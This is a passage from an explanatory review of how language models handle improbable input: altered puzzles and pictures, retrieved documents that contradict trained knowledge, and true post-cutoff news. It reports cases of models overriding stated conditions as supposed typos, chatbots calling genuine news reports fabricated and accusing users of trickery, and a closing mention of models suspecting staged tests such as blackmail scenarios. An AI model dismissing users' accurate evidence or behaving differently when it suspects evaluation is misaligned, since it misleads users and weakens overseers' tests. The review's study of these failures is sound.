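Asking a model to repeat, translate or decode a strange sentence is therefore a poor test of whether it read the sentence properly, because it may read the strange words correctly and still have trouble writing them. McCoy and colleagues also estimated probability with GPT-2, so their estimates only approximate the probabilities each tested model would assign.

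A chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy on the ciphers considerably, but the model still did better when the answer was probable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated four of the tasks with o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did much better than its predecessors but was also more accurate when the answer was probable. Running code removes much of the difficulty, as McCoy and colleagues noticed informally with a version of GPT-4 that could do so.

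### Altered puzzles

Changing one detail of a famous puzzle gives a more direct test, because the original is an obvious, more probable text that a model could mistake the new version for. In one famous puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, it is easy to see that they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

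Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial in this way and called the results "unpuzzles". Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75 to 20 percent correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 94 to 63 and o3 from 88 to 74. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer that nearly matched the original puzzle's solution for 31 of the 97 unpuzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 20. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

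To test whether the models simply couldn't solve the easy versions, Malek and colleagues took 64 of them and changed the setting while keeping the logic. For example, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs who switch to the third club whenever two rivals meet. All nine models tested did better on these rewritten problems than on the unpuzzles. GPT-4o rose from 33 to 52 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55 to 66 and o3 from 75 to 80. Some rewritten problems may have been clearer as well as less familiar, but this is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

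This result complicates the idea that models discount improbable text. Models did worse on the unpuzzle than on the football version, although the football version is probably less predictable overall, since few web pages contain anything like it. The unpuzzle is familiar except for one surprising token, like the long passage with "Peru" in it. Models seem most likely to misread a surprising detail when everything around it resembles a well-known text, so a high average surprisal may even make this kind of misreading less likely.

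Wrong solutions to altered puzzles don't always mean that the model misread the alteration. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered that a single colour was possible, but its argument was bad. It computed a quantity from the old proof, found that this quantity no longer ruled out a single colour, and drew its conclusion without showing how to get there. The value it computed follows from the new number of purple chameleons, 15, and not the original 13, so o1 had read the new number correctly and then applied the old method to it.

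### Conditions noted and then ignored

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to distinguish missing a condition from overriding it. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have simple answers. A second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judged whether they reflected the altered conditions. The researchers then calculated what share of the solutions that passed this check had the right final answer.

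The table gives their results on the puzzles for four models that can run with or without an extended reasoning mode.

| Model | Noted the condition, mode off | Noted the condition, mode on | Correct if noted, mode off | Correct if noted, mode on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |

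With extended reasoning, the two Qwen models noted the condition almost every time and still got most of the puzzles wrong. Their accuracy over all solutions also fell, from 68 to 37 percent for the smaller model, so the selection of solutions that passed the check does not fully explain the drop. Gemini's results hardly changed. The check relies on a language model's judgement of written reasoning, which may not fully record what the network used. Still, a mere failure to read the words would not easily explain these figures.

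In some cases, the model's written reasoning shows it overriding the input. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and answered with the Fibonacci sequence from the famous rabbit problem. Another puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated the statement as a typing error. Jang and colleagues call this pattern "input distrust". It is explicit noisy-channel inference with a very high estimate of how often users make mistakes.

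That estimate is plausible, since someone who posts a famous puzzle with one number changed may well have copied it wrongly. Jang and colleagues accept that suspecting an error is not in itself incorrect, so they told the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as written. On altered problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, three versions of this hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30 percent to between 36 and 43 percent, compared with 73 percent on the original problems. The samples are small and the altered problems may differ in difficulty, but suspicion of typing errors seems to explain only part of the gap.

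Longer reasoning also gave the model more opportunity to use the familiar method. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short at about 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30 to 51 percent. Its accuracy on the original problems fell from 73 to 29 percent, so a strict limit is not a general solution.

### Altered pictures

Vision-language models take pictures as well as text, and a familiar picture can prompt a familiar answer in much the same way. The effect depends on how probable each answer is for that general kind of picture, so the model need not assign a probability to the picture itself.

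In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to count parts in altered images, such as a shoe with four stripes instead of Adidas's three, or a chicken with three legs. The models had identified the subject and counted its parts correctly every time on a set of unaltered pictures. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17 percent, and was 1 percent for birds with an extra leg. About 76 percent of all answers gave the count that would be right for the unaltered version. That accounts for roughly nine errors in ten, whereas ordinary miscounting would have produced more varied answers.

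Two further tests changed how strongly the picture suggested the familiar answer but left the altered part in place. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Writing the subject's name on the picture, for example "Adidas" beside the four stripes, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The second test isolates this effect better, because removing the background also makes the picture simpler.

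Context alone can make a wrong answer likely, even when there is no familiar answer from training. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The grids were newly made, so they had no well-known answer, but the models often gave the number that the pattern predicted for that cell.

The models may have partly failed to see the fourth stripe and partly overridden what they saw. Under the noisy-channel rule, the prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker, so a model with only a vague impression of the stripes will tend to say "three" because that is how many such shoes have. Accuracy rose to about 40 percent with more reasoning, then declined as the reasoning got even longer, which suggests that some of the missing information was available to the models.

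### Models from 2026

The newest models in the unpuzzle tests were o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the picture tests date from about the same time. More recent but less direct evidence suggests that models now make far fewer mistakes on simple written questions.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test of 544 questions that people find easy. They wrote new seed questions and kept those that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. They then grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries across a whole family, the average for these five fell to 86 percent. These models could evidently answer nearly all the questions, but not every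 time.

The exam covers some abilities that misreading would damage, such as manipulating symbols by rule whatever they mean, or following an instruction that goes against the model's natural output, but most of it tests other things. A typical question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which has no well-known wrong answer. High scores on the exam therefore make it unlikely that the best models grossly misread short, simple questions, but they don't directly measure how the models treat altered versions of well-known questions.

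Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on picture puzzles and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring things the picture doesn't show, and 5 percent to faulty logic. Many of the perceptual failures have nothing to do with familiar answers. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the regions in a drawing, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while people averaged 96 percent. A model of this generation that miscounts the stripes on an altered shoe may be giving the number from the familiar logo, but it might have miscounted the stripes on an unfamiliar shoe too.

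## Believing documents that contradict what the model has learned

A model may read "Paris is in Peru" correctly but still reject the claim and answer that Paris is in France. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files before they answer, so their developers need to know what happens when the retrieved text is wrong, and when it is right and the model's training is out of date.

### The standard experiment

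Most studies of this question follow the same four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a question without any document and record its prior answer.
2. They write a document, or alter an existing one, so that it supports a different answer.
3. They put the document in the prompt and ask again.
4. They count how many replies give the document's answer (C), how many repeat the prior answer (M), and how many do neither.

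A common summary is the share of context-following among the replies that chose a side:

context-following rate = C / (C + M)

A model that gave the document's answer full weight would score 100 percent. A lower score means the model discounts the document, but the reason may not be that the document's answer is improbable. Discounting the document isn't always a fault, since most of the documents in these experiments are false.

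### From slight errors to absurd ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) assembled 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. They paired each question with a passage that contained the answer, then altered that answer to varying degrees. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

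One of their questions asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation in adults. The right answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o said 20 mg when it wasn't given a document.

| Dose given in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the true figure and a moderate exaggeration, but kept its prior answer when given the extreme values. It also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its prior answer than the 45 mg it accepted, so this question matches the results for the whole benchmark only roughly. Across the benchmark, the model was clearly less likely to adopt an altered value the further that value was from its prior answer.

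Even so, the models adopted many errors. GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 61 percent of cases where its prior answer was right and the document was wrong. Claude Opus did so in 31 percent, the lowest figure among the six models. Llama-3 gave the document's answer in 53 percent of such cases, its prior answer in 21 percent, and something else in 26 percent. The context-following rate excludes replies that match neither answer, so it can overstate how often a model adopts a document's errors. Llama-3's rate is 72 percent, higher than GPT-4o's 65 percent, although GPT-4o adopted more of the errors.

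Wu and colleagues also tested whether models follow a document less often when they are more confident in their prior answer. For three models whose token probabilities are available, they plotted the rate of following the document against the average probability of the tokens in the prior answer, with a separate line for each subject. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At a slope of −0.45, a model is 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document on questions where its prior answer is 10 points more probable. Over the full probability scale, the drop would be 45 points at that slope and 10 points at a slope of −0.1.

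Models were less likely to follow a document when its answer was far from the truth, and when they were confident in their prior answer. These two factors are easy to confuse, because a model that puts 99 percent of its probability on one answer has only 1 percent left for all the others. But among those others, "Sevastopol" may still be thousands of times more probable than a city that doesn't exist.

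The comical changes also made the wording improbable, which may have had a separate effect. Without a document, GPT-4o said that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. With a document that gave the city as "Simpsonsopolis", it said Simferopol, which is correct. The benchmark counts this as a failure to follow the document, but GPT-4o evidently used the document, since it got the answer wrong without it. Unless another clue revealed the city, GPT-4o recognised "Simpsonsopolis" as a distortion of the real name. This is the same noisy-channel correction that models apply to typing errors, and it may explain some of their apparent disbelief in absurd documents.

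GPT-4o's answers did not use all the information in its probabilities. Wu and colleagues took the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document, converted them to percentile ranks to make them comparable, and kept the answer with the higher rank. Among questions where either the document or the prior answer was right, accuracy rose from 62 to 75 percent, though the model ignored correct documents more often. On this benchmark, then, GPT-4o discounted improbable documents less than it should have.

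### An improbable claim or an incoherent passage

Earlier experiments had given contradictory results. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same kind. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". Models kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time when trained on one set of questions, and up to 75 percent when trained on a set about news articles.

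Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, first reproduced this stubbornness in newer models. They gave ChatGPT a sentence saying that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington D.C., although they had told it to use the evidence. Then, instead of swapping a name, they had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. One such passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, mentions a royal palace there and cites a government website. Given two such passages and nothing else, ChatGPT kept its prior answer in 4 percent of the cases where it chose a side, and GPT-4 in 9 percent.

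The claim that London is the capital of the USA is as improbable in a fluent passage as in a clumsy one, but the surrounding text differs. The clumsy passage still includes the Washington Monument, which a writer is far more likely to mention in a sentence about Washington than in one about London. That is evidence against the passage's claim, and the most likely explanation for the whole text is that somebody put in the wrong name. In the fluent passage, everything else fits the false answer. A model that resists the clumsy passage and accepts the fluent one may be correctly weighing both as evidence about what the writer meant, without penalizing improbability itself.

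An incoherent passage can look fine to a quick reader. Longpre and colleagues had human graders judge whether the new name was a grammatical replacement, and the graders accepted 84 percent of the same-kind swaps, compared with 98 percent of the original answers. A grammar check would not catch a passage that puts a monument in the wrong capital. The researchers also tried swaps that made no sense, such as having the United Nations guard the gates of heaven. The model kept the original answer most often, at least 83 percent of the time, when a name or other text replaced a number or date in passages from the training questions.

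Still, the two kinds of passage differ in more than coherence, since the fluent ones also argue for their claim and cite sources. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the disagreement between the early studies to coherence, but acknowledges that none of the paper's experiments vary it directly. The results do suggest that the arguments and citations are unnecessary, since recent models nearly always followed a single sentence that had neither.

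Training also explains part of why early models kept to answers they had learned. Longpre and colleagues trained models to answer questions from passages, and these models were most likely to keep an original answer if they had seen it in that training. Among replies that gave either the original answer or the passage's answer, the share giving the original rose from under 15 percent in the smallest model to at least 50 percent in the largest, which had 11 billion parameters. The share also rose when the training passages were less relevant to the questions, because a model trained on such passages learns that they are often useless. When the researchers added examples with swapped names to the training data, the share fell from 30 percent to 3 percent on the training questions. Models therefore learn how much weight to give a surprising passage, and a modest change in the training data can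 alter that weight.

### One false sentence, four ways of asking

Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions about films, books, people and places, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. For each question, a one-sentence document stated a false answer, drawn at random from answers of the same kind. The table shows how often the models gave that false answer in four situations. In the first, the document came directly before the question. In the second, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In the third, the user told the model to rely only on the document, and in the fourth, only on its own knowledge. The last two situations used 100 of the questions.

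| Model | Sentence alone | After stating its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 99.1 percent of the false sentences when they stood alone. The false answers were drawn at random, so some were absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, and another named a man who had died in 1954 as a director of *Breaking Bad*. Claude rejected only about four of the 450 sentences, so it rejected very few absurd ones, if any.

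GPT-5.5's rate fell to 85.1 percent once it had stated its own answer, but it still followed 98 percent of the sentences when the user's message merely reminded it of what it had said before. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a model's earlier answer weakens the document's influence only if it appears in the model's own turn. But the condition with the larger effect also announced that a new source disagreed, which the reminder did not, and this warning could have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek's fall to 53 percent is partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

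Models followed the false sentence less often when the facts were well known. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by views of the relevant Wikipedia page, a rough measure of how often the subject appeared in the model's training. After stating its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence on 95 percent of the most obscure questions and 72 percent of the most famous ones, compared with 85 and 54 percent for Llama. When the models were given only the false sentence, fame made little difference except for Llama. A strong prior answer therefore seems to protect a model mainly when something prompts the model to recall it.

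For most of the models, the instruction had a much larger effect than fame. Given the same false sentence, Claude followed it every time when told to use only the document and 8 percent of the time when told to use its own knowledge. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) similarly reports that eight models told to answer only from a contradicting document followed it in 95 to 99 percent of cases.

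These results also show a weakness of the standard experiment, since a model can give the document's answer because the user asked for it, without believing it. When a sentence appears directly before a question without explanation, a model could reasonably assume that it should use the sentence to answer. Some of the 99 percent is therefore probably compliance rather than belief. The low rates under "your own knowledge" show that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could still recall their prior answers.

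### Evidence on both sides, or no prior answer

Search results often disagree with one another, so a model also has to choose among documents. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage that supported their prior answer and one that contradicted it. GPT-4 kept its prior answer in 65 percent of the cases where it chose a side, compared with 9 percent when both passages contradicted it. On questions about the most popular subjects, it did so about 80 percent of the time. The researchers call this a strong confirmation bias, which describes GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept its prior answer 43 percent of the time, so it leaned slightly towards the contradicting passage.

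The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama2-7B evidently favoured the later passage: it kept its prior answer in 33 percent of cases when the passage supporting that answer came first, and in 83 percent when the contradicting passage came first.

Another test in the same study gives better evidence of discounting. The researchers replaced one of the two passages with a bare statement of its answer and left the other intact. When the bare statement agreed with ChatGPT's prior answer, ChatGPT chose it 44 percent of the time, about as often as it had chosen the full supporting passage. When the bare statement contradicted the prior answer, ChatGPT chose it only 19 percent of the time, down from 57 percent for the full contradicting passage. Apparently, only improbable claims need supporting detail to compete with a rival document. This is not necessarily a fault, since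 a careful person also asks for more evidence before accepting a surprising claim.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, compared questions about events before the end of the models' training with questions about later events, for which the models had no firm answer to begin with. They wrote a fluent false news passage for each question. Their basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43 percent of the earlier events and 92 percent of the later ones. For o4-mini, the figures were 34 and 81 percent. The difference was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, at 80 and 93 percent.

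The two sets contain different questions and may differ in difficulty. But the models could answer at most 10 percent of the later questions without a passage, which is the obvious reason they resisted so little. The difference in prompts also helps to explain why GPT-5.1 rejected more than half of the false passages about earlier events, when newer models accepted nearly every false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's simplest test. The basic FutureBench prompt invited the model to judge, and the simplest test did not.

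Lai and Huang then tried a prompt that seems more careful, telling the model to check the passage for reliability and then either answer from it or decline to answer. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1's rate of adopting false answers rose from 43 to 75 percent, and o4-mini's rose from 34 to 87 percent. Most of the new errors were on questions the models had answered correctly under the basic prompt. When the passage was true, GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, from 92 to 62 percent, nearly always because it declined to answer.

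The checking prompt also told models which source to use, and that instruction seems to have caused most of the harm. In a comparison on later events, telling models to put the passage first, without any checking, raised their adoption of false answers above the basic level, and adding the check lowered it again. A different prompt, which warned models that passages might be misleading and told them to put their own knowledge first, restored 83 to 99 percent of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced on earlier events. It changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point.

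### Turning false data into sentences

In all these experiments, the user asks a question to which the model may have its own answer. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, used a task that requires no such answer. They gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts, each fact consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and asked for one or a few sentences that expressed them. Some sets contained true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. In others, the researchers made the facts false by substituting real names, dates or places, and in a third group they used invented substitutes. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

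Another model, Kimi K3, rated how faithfully each text expressed its data on a scale from 1 to 5. Texts based on false data scored only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true data, and those based on invented data scored 0.03 points lower. Even this small difference may not be real, because on a sample that people had also rated, Kimi gave higher scores than the people did, and the gap was 0.19 points larger for true data than for false data.

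The size of the penalty depended on the judge. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rated the same texts, the penalty for false data was 0.18 points, more than three times as large. DeepSeek's ratings agreed less well with the human raters', especially on examples that the researchers had not used to refine its instructions. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they would have reported a clear effect of disbelief that was mostly a measurement artifact.

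One objection is that the models may not have recognized the data as false. The subjects were obscure, and even the best model correctly classified only 54 percent of the sets as true, false or invented, where guessing would give 33 percent. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the texts by how each model had classified the data. The large models scored 4.94 on data they had classified as true and 4.92 on data they had classified as false. Medium-sized models did slightly better on data they had classified as false. Only the small models did considerably worse on such data, dropping from 3.88 to 3.44.

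A few texts did provoke disbelief. When a text dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, on the grounds that he had not been born yet. An extra instruction to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by about 0.01 points, which is unsurprising if there was little disbelief to suppress.

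In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked models to copy out the sentence in a passage that answered a question. Performance changed little when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and some models copied slightly better from the least plausible passages. Models can do tasks like this without using their own answers at all, and they then hardly discount improbable claims.

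### The same falsehood in nineteen wordings

People rarely state their beliefs outright, and instead hedge, cite somebody or give orders. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) expressed each of 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. For the London claim, they followed each version by asking the model whether London was the capital of France and whether Paris was. A model counted as following the claim only if it said yes to the first question and no to the second, so a general tendency to agree could not inflate the result. They tested 18 open models and left out two that knew too few of the facts.

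Averaged over the other 16, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, emotional appeals and references to an authority persuaded more than chance would predict. Questions, statements with "might" and reports of somebody else's belief persuaded less. Much of this is good reading, since a user who mentions that a brother believes something has not said that it is true.

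Statements worded as if for a child are harder to explain this way. "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" is surely more unusual as a statement than "Isn't London the capital of France?" is as a question. Yet child-directed statements were among the most persuasive wordings, and questions were among the least. This contrast is rough because Du and colleagues did not compare the wordings by surprisal, but it gives no sign that models discount a claim because its phrasing is unusual. Whether the sentence asserts the claim, and how firmly, seems to matter more.

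Larger models were generally harder to persuade in the Llama and Gemma families, though not among the Qwen chat models. Further training also usually made models follow the context less. But the largest models can still be easy to persuade. In Jeripity Venkata's simplest test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed nearly every false sentence. Perhaps a yes-or-no question about whether Paris is the capital of France prompts the model to assess the claim, whereas it can answer "Who directed this film?" by copying the name from the line above.

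### How much the improbability of the claim matters

A claim can be improbable to a model that has no strong answer of its own. Suppose a model gives 99 percent probability to its own answer to one question and 1/1024 to the document's answer. On another question, it has no preferred answer and spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 names, including the one in the document. The document's answer has a surprisal of 10 bits in both cases. If surprisal determined how much the model discounts a claim, the model would discount both answers equally. The FutureBench results suggest that it would accept the second far more readily, because it has no strong competing answer.

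Sun and colleagues tested whether improbability matters when the model's prior answer stays the same, by contradicting that answer with more and less plausible passages. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to boulders thrown up by an impact, one passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and another to a dance party. The researchers then told the model to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its own answer 89 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 34 percent when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 72 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly. The implausible passages influenced the answer much less, which is the clearest case of discounting in these studies.

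GPT-5.2 also discounted implausible passages, even when told to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower on them than on passages that agreed with what it had learned. This conflicts with the perfect scores that Jeripity Venkata found under a similar instruction, but the tasks differed. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat a name from one short sentence, while GPT-5.2 had to explain itself and choose among four options after reading a longer text. A language model had also rewritten the implausible passages to make them less credible, which may also have made them less clear.

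In a third task from the same study, the models saw an agreeing and a contradicting passage together and had to report both answers. All six did better when the contradicting passage was implausible, GPT-5.2 by 7 points. If they had simply ignored implausible text, they would have left out claims like the dance party more often than claims like the gravity of Mars. They could report an incredible claim as one of two views, even though such claims had less influence on their own answers.

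In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) show that newer models still often accept plausible falsehoods. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could normally answer. The models resisted the false documents most on an older benchmark, where the documents contradict common sense. When the falsehoods concerned expert knowledge in psychology, economics and health, the models usually gave the document's answer, most often in psychology. They pointed out the conflict in only about a third of all replies, and least often in psychology. The benchmarks use different questions, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

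For every model, replies that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the prior answer. Luo and colleagues also found replies that mentioned it and followed the document anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers to the user. Some apparent trust in documents therefore comes from models that detected the conflict but still deferred to the document. Fixed parts of the network do not seem to determine whether a model follows its memory or the document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads that seem to favour one or the other can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

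Of the four candidate causes, the task generally has the largest effect. For four of the five models in Jeripity Venkata's study, changing the instruction changed how often the model followed the context by 49 to 94 percentage points, while the difference between obscure and famous facts was at most 31. DeepSeek was the exception, with 29 points for the instruction and up to 37 for fame. A strong prior answer has the next largest effect, but only when the model draws on it. An incoherent passage loses influence because the rest of its text supports another answer, which would be a good reason to doubt even an ordinary claim. The improbability of the claim itself has a clear effect only when the model has its own answer and the task leaves room to use it. When the user has not said which source to trust, the model will usually follow a fluent document with a surprising claim unless it already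 has a firm and different answer.

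## Taking true but unexpected input for fiction, error or a test

Most of the documents in the conflict experiments were false, so a model that discounted them was usually right. News is harder to judge. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. A model whose training data ended in 2024 would have had difficulty distinguishing a true report of this from a well-made fake.

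### Why the present looks improbable

A model's training data end at a date called its knowledge cutoff. A great many pages from before that date call Maduro the president of Venezuela, so the model has a firm prior answer, which the news contradicts. The date on the report is also odd. A text written in 2024 that describes 2026 as the present is a novel, a forecast, a planning exercise or a mistake, because the events of 2026 hadn't happened yet. In the training data, a date beyond the cutoff is therefore an almost perfect sign of invention.

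If a model isn't given the date, it has to guess, and it will probably guess too early. All its training data was written before the cutoff, and that data contains relatively little about the final months because people keep writing about any given month for years afterward. The model may therefore treat the latest well-covered period as the present.

The real gap between a model's training cutoff and its use varies a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Claude Fable 5.1 and its tests, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a release on 1 September. But people also use models long after their cutoff. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the version of ChatGPT that Wired asked about Maduro's capture had a cutoff of September 2024, 16 months before the event.

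### Disbelief with and without search results

The cases below come from users and journalists, who tend to publish conversations that go wrong, so these cases can't show how common this disbelief is.

| Model and date | What it doubted | What it had to go on | What changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, April 2025 | The year | Dates in a user's material | A question from the user, but only partly |
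| Gemini 3, November 2025 | The year | The user's word and attempted proofs, no search | A Google search |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Maduro's capture | The user's question, no search | A web search two days later |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, February 2026 | News from 2025 and 2026 | Real search results | Nothing; it usually answered correctly despite its doubts |
| ChatGPT, April 2026 | Maduro's capture | News reports pasted by the user | Headlines about a related scandal, but only partly |

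The Gemini 3 case involved Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access to the model. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had no internet connection at first and accused Karpathy of trickery. It accepted that it was 2025 when he let it search, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*.

In the forum post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes using Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about AI. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that precede a user's messages, gave the date as 18 November 2025, but Gemini's chain of thought treated this as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction. It did so partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released.

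Gemini 2.5's mistakes look less like a considered judgement about the evidence. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports that the model attributed some 2025 dates to a faulty system clock. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. Another user's report, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, quotes a reply that gives 3 April 2025 as the current date but treats January and March of that year as the future.

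In *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Wired reports asking several chatbots about the raid on the morning it happened. Claude first replied that the raid hadn't happened as of its training cutoff, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the events. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and did not correct itself. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The model is unlikely to have been retrained in two days, so CJR concludes that the error came from ChatGPT's inconsistency in deciding when to search.

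The search service Perplexity also denied the capture. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. If the system flagged the question because the news sounded improbable, that judgment kept it from finding the evidence that would have confirmed the capture.

Search results don't always remove a model's doubt, but they can still lead it to the right answer. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user asked Gemini 3.0 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model found news from 2026 and described it in its chain of thought as "alternate reality or satire", but then correctly named Pete Hegseth. On another question, it decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it should answer as if they were real. The user found that its final answers were nearly always reasonable. In the same month,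 six chatbots were given multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC reports for the audit in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.7 percent correctly. The questions were about details such as figures and places, so they left little room for denying that an event had happened. Even so, Gemini seems to have been able to follow its search results without believing them.

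The most stubborn case of a model rejecting pasted text is in *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite. It reproduces a long exchange from April 2026 with an unspecified version of ChatGPT. The blogger supplied a BBC report on Maduro's capture, an Associated Press (AP) report that mentioned it and finally the full transcript of a presidential address. ChatGPT called all three fabricated. Its evidence against the BBC report included missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which are typical of text copied from a web page. In a single reply, it faulted the AP report for internal contradictions and for being "almost too coherent", criteria that together would rule out any report.

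ChatGPT changed its answer only when the blogger brought up headlines about an American soldier who had bet on the raid and won about $400,000. It first judged that the betting story was probably real, and then, when asked to look into the raid itself, accepted that Maduro was in US custody. The headlines were decent evidence, because a forger would be less likely to invent a minor scandal that followed from a president's capture than the capture itself. But the AP report was evidence of the same kind, since it was mainly about how long Venezuela's acting president could stay in office. ChatGPT had also denied that Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor of New York, and it withdrew that denial a month later when the blogger merely asked whether it had changed its mind.

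In Lai and Huang's FutureBench tests, models accepted most false passages about events after their cutoff, so these cases don't show that models generally distrust such news. The models in these cases rejected facts on questions to which they already had a firm and much-repeated answer, such as what year it is or who governs a country.

### Scenarios too contrived to be real

A situation can also seem unreal for reasons other than its date. Developers test models in staged scenarios, such as one where the model can blackmail somebody, and models sometimes write that they are probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

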